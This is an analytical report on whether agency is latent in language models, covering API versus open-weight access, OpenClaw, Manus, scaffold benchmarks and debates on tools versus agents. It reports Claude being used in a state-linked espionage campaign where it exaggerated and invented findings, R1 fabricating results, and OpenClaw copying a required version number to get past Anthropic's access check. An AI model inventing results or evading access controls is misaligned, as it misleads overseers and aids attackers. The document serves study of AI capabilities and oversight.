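A developer may sell a strong reasoning model without building agents itself. Its ability to prevent others from building agents with the model depends on how they access it.

In its own app, the developer writes all the software around the model and can leave out the tools and the loop. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's program send text to the model and receive the reply, usually for a fee per token. The customer needs nothing more to run the line `reply = model(history)` in the eight-line loop. Such loops are awkward to ban because an ordinary chat program also resends the whole conversation with every message, although a history full of commands and error messages strongly suggests a loop. If the developer publishes the weights, people can run the model on their own computers without contacting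 the developer again.

| | Developer's app | API | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the scaffold | Developer | Customer | Anyone |
| Can the developer see how people use the model? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can it cut someone off? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can outsiders retrain the model? | No | Only if the developer offers this | Yes |

### OpenClaw

In November 2025 Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released a free personal agent called Clawdbot, which he later renamed OpenClaw. It gave a language model lasting memory, tools and a connection to messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. A user could text it a task, and it would browse the web, run commands or update a calendar. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reports that the project had 247,000 GitHub stars by early March and more than 135,000 running copies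 in April.

OpenClaw's documentation page *Anthropic* describes three ways to connect OpenClaw to Claude. With an API key, a code that identifies a paying customer, OpenClaw sends requests straight to Anthropic, which charges for every token of text. OpenClaw can also operate a copy of Claude Code that the user has installed and signed in to with a monthly subscription, or use a long-lived login token that Claude Code generates for the subscriber.

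Requests on the third route include a Claude Code version number, which Anthropic checks before it allows access to newer models. If Anthropic rejects the number as too old, OpenClaw copies the required number from the rejection and tries again. The check therefore causes at most one failed request each time OpenClaw starts.

OpenClaw works with many other companies' models too. OpenRouter's *OpenClaw* counts 504 that people have run in it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to model providers. In early December 2026, the ten most popular had processed about 8.5 trillion tokens in a month, and models from Chinese companies accounted for 94% of that. Step 5 Preview, from the company StepFun, came first with 3 trillion. The only American models in the top ten were NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The ranking leaves out everyone who connects to a model company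 directly, so Claude's absence doesn't show that few people use it in OpenClaw.

### Anthropic and Google respond

The conflict between OpenClaw and the model companies was mostly about money. Subscriptions have a flat monthly price that suits a person typing questions, but an agent can run all night. The Next Web estimates that one OpenClaw instance running for a full day could use $1,000 to $5,000 worth of tokens at API prices, while Anthropic's Max subscription cost $200 a month.

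In January 2026, Anthropic began to block tools, including the open-source coding agent OpenCode, that posed as Claude Code to use a customer's subscription. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said these tools caused faults it could not diagnose, while many developers suspected the reason was cost. In February, Google restricted the accounts of people who had reached its Gemini models by connecting OpenClaw to Antigravity, its coding product. It restored the accounts within days, but PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Google kept the ban on using outside tools with an Antigravity login and told users to get an API key.

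Anthropic went further on April 4, when it stopped letting subscribers use their plans for OpenClaw. TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* quotes Anthropic's explanation that such tools "put an outsized strain on our systems". Some users reported that their costs rose by a factor of 10 to 50. Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of locking out open source.

The policy did not last. In May, Anthropic announced that it would readmit outside agents under a separate monthly credit, while OpenAI tried to attract dissatisfied users, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Anthropic paused that plan too on June 15, and its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026) states that outside apps still draw on ordinary subscription limits. A stricter rule in Anthropic's *Legal and compliance* requires companies that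 build products on Claude to use API keys and bars them from sending their customers' requests through subscriptions.

These limits made Claude more expensive to run as an agent for a few months, but users could always run it with an API key. They also had alternatives. OpenCode's creator announced that the company would work with OpenAI to let people use their Codex subscriptions in OpenCode. Hugging Face's *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026) explained how to switch to the open-weight model GLM-5 through a hosted service, or run a Qwen model on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory.

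This is a weak test of what a determined developer could do. Anthropic included its own agent, Claude Code, in the same subscriptions, so it was clearly not trying to withhold autonomy. A developer with that aim could refuse API requests that looked like an agent's. It would lose a lot of business, and its customers could still take their scaffolds to a competitor.

Anthropic has also cut off particular companies, with mixed results. In June 2025, it withdrew most of the Claude capacity it supplied to the coding tool Windsurf, with less than a week's notice. Windsurf let users supply their own API keys, promoted Gemini as a replacement, and regained access for paying users some weeks later. In January 2026, staff at the competing developer xAI lost the Claude access they had through Cursor, another coding tool. Anthropic could enforce that block because Cursor cooperated.

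### Manus

A company can build a product on this kind of access. Manus, a general-purpose agent from a Chinese startup, attracted wide attention in March 2025. Its co-founder Ji confirmed that it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several Qwen models the startup had fine-tuned. The Decoder (2025) describes a scaffold with separate agents for planning, supplying knowledge and carrying out the work. The agent carrying out the work had no access to the details of the others, which kept its prompt short.

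Fortune (2025) reports complaints that the early Manus product was slow, made factual mistakes and sometimes crashed before finishing, probably because the startup had too little computing power. Manus shows that outsiders could by then build a commercial agent from other companies' models. It is weaker evidence of latent agency, because the startup retrained some of those models and Anthropic had not published how much agent training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had received.

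### An espionage campaign

Attackers can build on someone else's model in the same way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes an operation that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers built a framework around Claude Code and used it against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the system automated 80% to 90% of the work.

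People still chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by reporting login details that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. DeepSeek-R1 also made up results in METR's tests, though Claude was a newer model and had tools that actually ran its commands.

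The 80% to 90% figure is Anthropic's estimate of how much of the labor was automated. It doesn't mean the system could have completed that share of attacks alone, because the few decisions people made may have determined whether the rest of the work was useful. The campaign is also poor evidence that agency was latent, since Anthropic develops Claude as a coding agent. It does show one advantage of keeping the weights private, because Anthropic could see what the attackers were doing and close their accounts. It couldn't have done this if they had been running a downloaded model.

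### From 19% to 71% with the same model

Zheng, Han and colleagues found in *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) that changing the software around an open-weight model can greatly raise its score. They ran OpenClaw with Z.ai's GLM 5.1 on 350 real software bugs in eight groups of programming languages. OpenClaw was not built for SWE-bench's format, so they wrote an adapter to connect the two. OpenClaw resolved 19.3% of the bugs with a minimal adapter and 71.2% with a full one.

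With the minimal adapter, the model had to write its patch as text, with correct line numbers and surrounding code. The testing software could not apply 69.1% of these patches. The full adapter let the model edit the files directly and then recorded the changes itself, which reduced failures to less than 1.5%.

In the minimal version, only 30.9% of the patches were usable and 19.3% were correct, so about 62% of the usable patches were correct. If the same share of usable patches had been correct in the full version, OpenClaw would have scored about 61%. Formatting therefore accounts for roughly 42 of the 52 points gained. This estimate may be a little high, because the bugs for which the model produced a usable patch were perhaps easier than the rest. Even so, most of the gain came from fixing the formatting, and GLM 5.1 did not become much better at finding or fixing bugs.

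Zheng and colleagues then used the full adapter to compare scaffolds. This table gives the share of bugs resolved, averaged over three runs. It leaves out a seventh scaffold, which was improved automatically using the same bugs it was tested on.

| Scaffold | GLM 5.1 | Qwen 3.6-flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hermes Agent | 73.1% | 62.8% | 81.7% |
| OpenClaw | 71.2% | 60.9% | 79.8% |
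| ZeroClaw | 69.7% | 58.3% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 69.1% | 56.8% | 76.5% |
| nanobot | 68.7% | 52.5% | 79.6% |
| GenericAgent | 62.9% | 38.5% | 71.5% |

The scaffold mattered most for Qwen, the weakest model, whose best and worst scaffolds were 24 points apart. For the other two models the gap was 10 points. An outsider could get good results cheaply. Running Hermes Agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on all 350 bugs cost $36, or about 10 cents per bug. With GLM 5.1, it cost $389.

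At least two of these models almost certainly had agent training. Z.ai promotes the GLM-5 family for "agentic engineering", and the Qwen team advertises the "agentic coding power" of Qwen 3.6. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash probably had some too, since DeepSeek now publishes its own agent scaffold. So these scores show how well outsiders can run an open model that has already been trained for agentic work.

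### Small models that stop too soon

Much smaller models need more help. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, tested models that people can run on a home computer. They wrote 18 tasks, such as cleaning a set of data or locating and fixing a bug, and had software check the files that each agent produced. Scores run from 0 to 1, with credit for partial success. Mingbird is their own scaffold, and the other three are existing open-source ones. The columns give each model's size in billions of parameters:

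| Scaffold | 2 | 4 | 12 | 35 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mingbird | 0.821 | 0.876 | 0.906 | 0.941 |
| Goose | 0.271 | 0.801 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| OpenCode | 0.017 | 0.465 | 0.539 | 0.896 |
| agent-mini | 0.247 | 0.706 | 0.576 | 0.092 |

The largest model's lowest score reflects a faulty connection between agent-mini and the model. The smallest model, Google's gemma4:e2b, had at least 90 minutes for each task, but in the three existing scaffolds, 53 of its 54 runs ended within two minutes. It had barely started, so these scores are weak evidence about whether it could do the work.

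When the model reports that it has finished, Mingbird checks whether the required files exist and the tests pass, and if not, it sends the model back to work. Wang and Huang switched off five of the six checks and ran the smallest model on 18 new tasks. Its average score fell from 0.861 to 0.710, a loss of 0.15 with a 95% range of 0.06 to 0.25. They also tried telling the model to check its work and continue if anything was missing. This did not help Mingbird or Goose, or significantly narrow the gap between Mingbird and any other scaffold.

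Like GPT-4 in 2023, the small model had considerable competence that a plain loop could not use. The scaffold supplied the missing persistence through about 12,000 lines of Python that people had written with this kind of failure in mind. Step 1 of the latent agency argument fails here in an unusual way, because the scaffold contained little knowledge of the tasks but a lot about how to finish one.

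The size of the gain is less certain than its direction, because Wang and Huang designed both the scaffold and the tasks. They also used τ²-bench, an independent test in which an agent serves simulated customers. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.856 there in Mingbird, 0.791 in the benchmark's own simple agent and 0.737 in OpenCode. Mingbird's lead over OpenCode was 0.12, compared with 0.41 on Wang and Huang's own tasks. The Qwen model's good score in the simple agent also suggests that it had already been trained to use tools. It is unclear how much of this training the smaller Gemma model had.

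Adding features did not reliably improve the scaffold. On nine of the tasks, a later version of Mingbird scored 0.788 with the smallest model, down from 0.914. In one run with the 4-billion-parameter model, the agent kept loading the same two sets of instructions in turn until it reached its limit, and never wrote a file. The software checked for identical repeated actions, so it did not stop the cycle.

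### What a developer can withhold

A developer can withhold several things besides the loop, and they are not equally easy to replace:

| Withheld | What an API customer can do | What someone with the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent training | Explain the tools in the prompt, add checks | Train the model further |
| Long context | Save notes, start fresh copies | The same, or retrain the model |
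| Reuse of private reasoning | Have the model write notes | Keep all the reasoning |
| High request rate | Pay more, spread work over several companies | Buy or rent more hardware |
| Anonymous access | Go through an intermediary, choose another model | Nothing, since no account is needed |

Agent training is probably the most valuable of these for a developer to withhold from API customers. A customer can adapt a scaffold to a model without agent training, as METR did for R1 in under a week, but R1 still invented results afterward. People with the weights can train the model on records of successful work, and a few dozen examples may be enough if the model has already been trained to use tools.

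Restrictions on private reasoning can also matter a lot, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Anthropic already lets its recent models reuse their earlier reasoning only if the preceding conversation is unchanged, and a different model usually can't read it. OpenClaw's developers therefore had to stop rewriting the instructions at the start of a conversation and add updates at the end instead. A model developer could go further and return no reusable reasoning, though that would make the model worse for customers who want long conversations without autonomy.

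A long context is less essential. NVIDIA explains how to run OpenClaw on a home computer with a Qwen model and a context of about 65,000 tokens, compared with a million for Claude Opus 5.5. The smaller context is enough for many small tasks, and a scaffold can summarize older material, though the summary may omit a detail that matters later.

Limits on the number of requests mostly affect large projects. They would have seriously hindered a group like the 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, but they would hardly affect one agent that answers messages and books appointments. Identity checks may be stronger, because they make it harder for someone to return under another name after a ban. But they protect only the models of companies that use them, and OpenClaw's users can choose from hundreds of other models.

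A developer that keeps its weights private can make autonomy less reliable and more expensive, and watch for misuse, but it can't do much about a customer who discreetly runs the model in a loop through the API. Once it publishes the weights, it loses most of its influence over how people use the model.

### The Claude Code leak

If scaffolds are valuable, a developer might also try to keep its best one secret. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked the code of Claude Code. Gundlach and colleagues mention the leak in arguing that companies should protect scaffolds, perhaps as carefully as they protect models.

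How much a leak matters depends on how closely the scaffold and the model fit together. Anthropic can train Claude inside Claude Code, then adjust Claude Code to suit the new Claude. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that this could make the two work much better together than either would with a different model or scaffold. A thief would then need both the scaffold and the model's weights to get the full benefit. If the scaffold instead works well with any model, a single leak could improve many models. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a company could reduce this risk by making its scaffold depend on services only it can provide.

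The evidence that models work best in their developers' own scaffolds is mixed. Claude Code did exceptionally well on one benchmark, and models trained in one scaffold have sometimes done much worse in another. But METR found Claude Code no better than a plain loop for Opus 4.5. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek's model did better in three outsiders' scaffolds than in DeepSeek's own, although it is not known whether DeepSeek trained the model in its own scaffold. An outsider with a strong agent-trained model may gain little from a company's secret scaffold. Someone with a weak model would gain more from a good scaffold, but not necessarily from one designed for Claude.

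### Allowing for outside scaffolds in evaluations

Outsiders' scaffolds make it harder to judge a model before its release. An evaluator who tested gemma4:e2b only in Goose would have recorded a score of 0.271 and missed most of what the model could do. With the minimal adapter, OpenClaw and GLM 5.1 would have looked almost unable to repair software.

Gundlach and colleagues recommend choosing a scaffold to suit the test's purpose. To learn how a model will perform in ordinary use, the evaluator should run it in the scaffold customers will have. To learn the most it can do, the evaluator should try several scaffolds and take the best result. The evaluator should then test the winning scaffold on new tasks, because the highest of many scores is partly luck.

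A high score can also mislead. Zheng and colleagues found that the test environments for many of their bugs still contained later versions of the code, including the developers' fixes. When they removed those versions, Claude Opus 4.7's score in OpenClaw fell by 8 points.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI makes similar advice a commitment for developers who choose to sign it. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories agree to use elicitation that is at least state of the art. It should match both what people who want to misuse the model could realistically achieve and the scaffolds and tools the developer expects in normal use. Under the misuse requirement, a company that sells only a chat app would still have to test its model as an agent if outsiders could realistically misuse it with their own scaffolds.

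An evaluation can include only scaffolds that already exist or that the evaluator can build. METR proposed adding a safety margin to measured scores to allow for later improvements, but its GPT-4 experiment left the right size for that margin very uncertain. For models with published weights, the margin also has to cover further training by outsiders, and the developer can't withdraw the model if the margin proves too small.

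## Who supplied the agency in each case

An evaluator who tries several scaffolds learns how much a model can do, but not where the ability came from. The table below takes one system from each of the ten cases and names the main source of its competence, goal, persistence and knowledge of the task. "Model" covers everything that came with the model, however it was trained. The last column gives a judgment on whether the model's training included practice as an agent.

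| System | Competence | Goal | Persistence | Task knowledge | Agent training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in AutoGPT | Model | People | Scaffold, weakly | Model | None stated |
| GPT-4 in METR's basic scaffold | Model | People | Probably post-training | Model | Unknown amount |
| Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent | Model | People | Model | Model, perhaps from memory | Very probably |
| Kimi K3 in openJiuwen | Model | People | Model, helped by a time-out | Model | Very probably |
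| DeepSeek-R1 in Triframe | Model | People | Model and scaffold | Model | Almost none |
| Codey in FunSearch | Model and evaluator | People | Scaffold | People and model | None reported |
| gpt-4.1-mini on Tower of Hanoi | Model and voting | People | Scaffold | People | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, with the adapter | Model | Model had to discover it | Model, with memory kept by the scaffold | Model | Very probably |
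| Claude Opus 4.6 writing poem prompts, with handoffs | Model | People | Scaffold | Model, with a hint from people | Very probably |
| gemma4:e2b in Mingbird | Model | People | Scaffold | Model | Unclear |

The model supplied at least part of the competence in every case, and people nearly always set the goal. The systems differ most in where persistence came from. It came mainly from the scaffold in five systems and mainly from the model in three, and the models in those three had very probably had agent training. This fits the view that agent training supplies persistence, but those models are also newer and better at reasoning. Opus 4.6 is an exception, since it had very probably had agent training but still stopped early without handoffs.

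### Grading scaffolds by the decisions they leave

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* proposes three levels of scaffold, based on who makes the decisions that a test is meant to measure. Its main example is a benchmark in which an agent collects trade records from a simulated online service. The agent has to fetch every page, retry after faults, remove duplicates and totals, and submit what remains.

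- **L0:** the scaffold does all of this, and the model only fills in a template.
- **L1:** the scaffold does the routine work, and the model decides whether to retry or skip a page after a fault.
- **L2:** the model makes every decision and writes out the final records itself.

At L0, agents running Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. In a later test, seven models submitted identical data. At L2, scores based on the correct records ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open-weight models.

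L2 has its own problem, because it tests clerical work as well as agency. Llama 3.3, one of the models that scored zero, had retrieved about 83% of the records at L1 but submitted nothing usable when it had to write them all out. L1 was meant to separate agency from clerical work, but its only decision for the models was whether to skip a page, and none chose to in 120 runs, so we can't learn anything about the models from that decision.

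The L2 runs also include a clear example of recovery that depended on the model. GPT-4o solved the duplicates task in 14 of 30 repeated runs with the same scaffold. It changed a faulty request for page 0 in all 14 of those runs and in none of the other 16.

The levels were designed for one benchmark, so they fit the ten cases only roughly. Tower of Hanoi is close to L0, since a short program could have made every move. FunSearch and Agentless are nearer L1, because the model makes judgments but code determines what happens next. AutoGPT, mini-SWE-agent and the ARC-AGI-3 adapter are close to L2. Mingbird leaves most decisions to the model, except whether the work is finished.

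A scaffold can leave every decision to the model and still help it a great deal, as the adapter did for GPT-6 Astra.

### Three meanings of "latent"

People who call agency latent can mean that it is *promptable*, *quickly trainable* or merely *learnable*.

Promptable agency is already present in the model and needs only the right instructions and a loop. The best evidence for it is that PaLM, a base model, succeeded in ReAct and R1 succeeded in Triframe. The adapted scaffold for o1-preview is also evidence, though other models carried out some of its advice. AutoGPT and the GPT-4 base model in METR's tests are evidence against it, because both usually failed to finish their tasks. GPT-6 Astra's gain on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a poor scaffold can hide agency, but that agency may well have come from agent training.

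Agency is quickly trainable if a small change to the model is enough to produce it. METR viewed GPT-4's agency this way when it classed many agent failures as spurious. The experiments that trained only 100 parameters make this idea plausible, as does Kimi-Dev's efficient move to an open-ended loop. LIMI is weaker evidence because its starting model could already act as an agent.

Learnable agency is agency that a model does not yet have but could acquire with enough training, as the small models in Harness-Zero acquired some of the procedures in their specialized scaffolds. Calling this "latent" makes the word too broad, because a base model would then have a latent ability to do almost anything. FunSearch and Tower of Hanoi are not evidence about latent agency in any of the three senses, since neither required the model to direct its own work.

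Promptable agency is the only kind available to every API customer. Quickly trainable agency usually requires access to the model's weights, and learnable agency may require a developer's resources.

### A typist and a chess engine

Suppose a person who knows nothing about computers asks a model to repair a server. The person types every command the model suggests and reports what appears on the screen. The model receives the same text as it would from the eight-line loop, and it needs just as much skill to repair the server.

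In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a distinction between tools and agents. As *Tools versus agents* quotes it, a tool calculates which action would best achieve some aim and explains the result to a person, while an agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. By that definition, replacing the typist with the line `result = run(action)` turns a tool into an agent without changing the model.

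Karnofsky thought separating calculation from execution was good for safety, because programmers could keep the calculation and display its result instead of acting on it. But an API customer can reverse that change just as easily. The typist contributes the chance to refuse, which does little good if the typist can't tell whether what they're typing will fix something or cause a disaster.

Suppose a loop sends each position in a game to a chess engine, plays the engine's move, waits for the opponent and repeats until the game ends. The loop contains no chess strategy, but the loop and engine together can win a 60-move game without help. We could reasonably conclude that the chess skill was already in the engine, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the engine also had a general ability to act, which a better loop could direct toward booking flights.

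A loop has little to do in chess, because the position contains almost all the information the engine needs, the rules determine the available moves, and the game has a definite end. Tower of Hanoi is similar. Someone repairing a server, by contrast, has to work out what the options are, what to remember and whether the repair succeeded. Success in a loop is better evidence of general agency when the model has to work these things out itself, as it does in ARC-AGI-3 and in fixing many software bugs.

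The engine may also have been trained in this loop. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, first learned to predict moves from human games and then became superhuman by playing against itself. That self-play was agent training for one game, so AlphaGo's final strength wouldn't satisfy step 2 of the latent agency argument.

### Model or whole system

Several philosophers have concluded that a language model by itself is not an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, describe ChatGPT as "a library-that-talks", which can take part in purposeful tasks but has no autonomous agency. van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, hold that a system is an agent only if its history, its changing range of actions and its surroundings always influence what it does and what it aims for. They thought the models of the time did not meet this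 condition, but that a model within a suitable architecture might.

*A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024) describes such an architecture, in which software stores an agent's beliefs, desires and plans as ordinary sentences and determines which of them are given to the model when it selects an action. The model does all the relevant information processing, and the architecture makes the resulting behavior coherent.

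Replacing one part makes this division easy to see. When OpenClaw's user switches from Claude to a Qwen model, the saved goals, notes and unfinished jobs remain, but the quality of the work may change. If the user keeps Claude and deletes OpenClaw, the skill remains but the unfinished jobs are gone. Agent training makes the division less clear, because the model then carries habits such as checking its work into any scaffold.

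It makes no difference to someone harmed by a running agent whether the model or the scaffolding supplied the agency. Safety tests should therefore examine the whole system, since a model's answer about what it would do may not match what it does with tools and a long history. The distinction matters much more to a developer deciding what to release, because it determines how much an outsider would have to build to get a working agent.

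### Will tools become agents anyway?

Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that withholding agency from AIs is unlikely to last because agents will outcompete tools. The economic half of the argument starts with the delay that human oversight adds. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double the system's speed. As the AI gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the remaining delay.

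People may also come to contribute little. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later they mostly selected from the computer's suggestions. According to Gwern, by about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

The other half of the argument is that acting makes a system better at learning and prediction. Suppose a laboratory wants to find a material's melting point to within a thousandth of a given temperature range. A fixed plan of evenly spaced tests needs about 1,000 tests. If the laboratory chooses each temperature after seeing the previous result, it can halve the remaining range with each test and finish in 10. Gwern extends this to AI systems that choose what to read, how long to compute and which data to collect.

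Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to just answer, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. Gwern acknowledges that this holds only if the agent has learned when acting is useful. GPT-4o apparently had not learned this, since it fixed more bugs in Agentless than in SWE-agent, which gave it far more freedom. The argument is more convincing about what developers will eventually build than about any particular model.

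It also doesn't depend on latent agency, because people could add agency that wasn't there before. Gwern does offer some support for the stronger claim. GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict text, and Gwern considers imitation learning a form of reinforcement learning.

According to *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of general AI. The chatbots of 2022 and early 2023 fitted that expectation fairly well, but by 2026 the leading companies were selling agents and training models to be better agents. This supports Gwern's prediction about incentives. It doesn't show that every developer must build agents, although those that don't may lose customers to competitors that do.

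A forum post, *LLMs as a planning overhang*, concludes from similar premises that it might be safer to develop agents sooner and slow down the development of tools. If agents are coming anyway, they will be able to use the planning ability of whatever tools exist when they arrive, and slower tool development would leave them less of it. This is almost the opposite of the Scientist AI plan. The argument depends heavily on the assumptions that nobody can prevent dangerous agents and that early agents will be weak enough to learn from safely.

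### How much ability is still hidden?

An overhang is ability that a model already has but nobody has drawn out. The post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that the overhang is large and that people consistently underestimate it. Companies put much more effort into building the next model than into studying the current one, and people discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities only after OpenAI released it. If the same is true today, a model could pass a danger threshold long before a test detects it.

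Some people who replied to the post doubted that better scaffolds would reveal much. One pointed out that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench in a minimal scaffold and 74% in a better one. The same commenter noted that METR's work on GPT-4 had produced a far smaller gain than OpenAI's post-training. In the commenter's view, METR would have done better to wait six months for a better-trained model.

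The bug-repair scores allow a rough comparison between improving the scaffold and improving the model. Moving Claude 3.7 Sonnet from mini-SWE-agent to the best other open scaffold added 10.4 points. Keeping mini-SWE-agent and moving to Claude Sonnet 4, which came out about three months later, added 12.1 points. In this instance, waiting for the newer model helped slightly more than switching to the better scaffold did.

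ARC-AGI-3 is a much better example for the other side, because new scaffolds greatly raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games without further training. However, part of the gain with Schema came from the method its builders supplied.

The two sides disagree mostly about what ability prompting can bring out, and they are closer on training. The post's author counts further training among the ways to uncover hidden ability, and the commenter who doubted scaffolds was more worried about a training overhang, citing the success of reasoning models.

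Another participant suggested testing whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if given the best available elicitation. That would be a fair test if the scaffolds contained no new knowledge of the tasks. A different proposal was to assume that, with more elicitation, a model could do about as well on messier work as it does on the tasks developers train on. Evaluators could calculate an estimate this way, but they couldn't rule out abilities that nobody has thought to test.

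### The safety case for scaffolds

Agency may be safer when a scaffold supplies it. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano favors agents built from steps and connections that people can understand. An overseer can read the plan, see which subtask went wrong and change the instructions. Training a model on the final outcome of long tasks may produce plans inside the model that nobody can read.

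For a given level of ability, Christiano would prefer a smaller model in a better scaffold to a larger model that needs less help. He expects this to make oversight easier and to lower the risk of a model that behaves well only while it is being trained or watched. He is much less certain that people should deliberately speed up work on agents.

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, doubted that agents would develop through scaffolding. He expected companies to train models on complicated tasks from beginning to end, and said he knew of almost no task on which splitting up the work beat a good prompt. Another commenter cited Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft by writing code, whose performance fell when researchers removed parts of its scaffold. Habryka agreed that it was a good example but still thought a company like OpenAI would mostly rely on training.

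Events since then have supported Habryka's forecast. SWE-agent's developers dropped most of its special features as models improved, and Anthropic removed parts of the scaffold it uses for long projects. Christiano's comparison could still be correct, but fewer developers now have a commercial reason to act on it.

A system can also be hard to understand even when its steps are readable. GPT-6 Astra wrote its game notes in its own shorthand. Software that rewrites scaffolds automatically, as in HarnessCompass, could make the scaffold hard to follow. *Position* (2025) adds that memory, tools and planning modules don't fully correct the weaknesses of the underlying model. An overseer could read every command R1 wrote in METR's tests and still be misled by a result R1 had invented.

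The safety case is strongest when the developer also runs the agent, because an outsider who wants to misuse a model has no reason to let anyone inspect the scaffold.

### The six steps against the ten cases

| Step of the argument | Supported by | Weakened by |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The scaffold holds little skill | mini-SWE-agent, METR's ReAct loop, the ARC-AGI-3 adapter | Tower of Hanoi, Schema, Mingbird |
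| 2. The model had no agent training | PaLM in ReAct, FunSearch, R1 (nearly) | Recent SWE-bench results, the 2026 comparisons, most models used in OpenClaw |
| 3. Together they finish multi-step tasks | R1 on shorter tasks, recent SWE-bench results, GPT-6 Astra | AutoGPT, BabyAGI, the GPT-4 base model |
| 4. The ability was already in the model | PaLM, R1, o1-preview | METR's GPT-4 comparison, Agentless, the poem agents' need for handoffs |
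| 5. Scaffolds are cheap to write | mini-SWE-agent, R1's adaptation in under a week | Mingbird's 12,000 lines, scaffolds tailored to one kind of task |
| 6. Withholding agent training does not withhold autonomy | R1 on shorter tasks, retraining of open weights | The GPT-4 base model, R1's invented results |

Step 4 follows only if steps 1 to 3 all hold for the same system. Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent satisfies steps 1 and 3 but probably not step 2. The Tower of Hanoi system satisfies step 3 only because people supplied its strategy, which step 1 rules out. The GPT-4 base model satisfies steps 1 and 2 but not step 3, because it seldom finished a task.

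PaLM and R1 come closest to satisfying all three. PaLM had no agent training and ran in a simple loop, but its tasks were text games and its prompt contained similar examples. R1's tasks were much more varied, but METR published no score for it in a plain loop, so we don't know how much of its success depended on Triframe.

Step 6 can still hold without step 4 if an outsider can retrain the model to give it the missing practice. An API customer who can't retrain it may still be able to automate a long job by using code to direct the work, as in FunSearch and Agentless.
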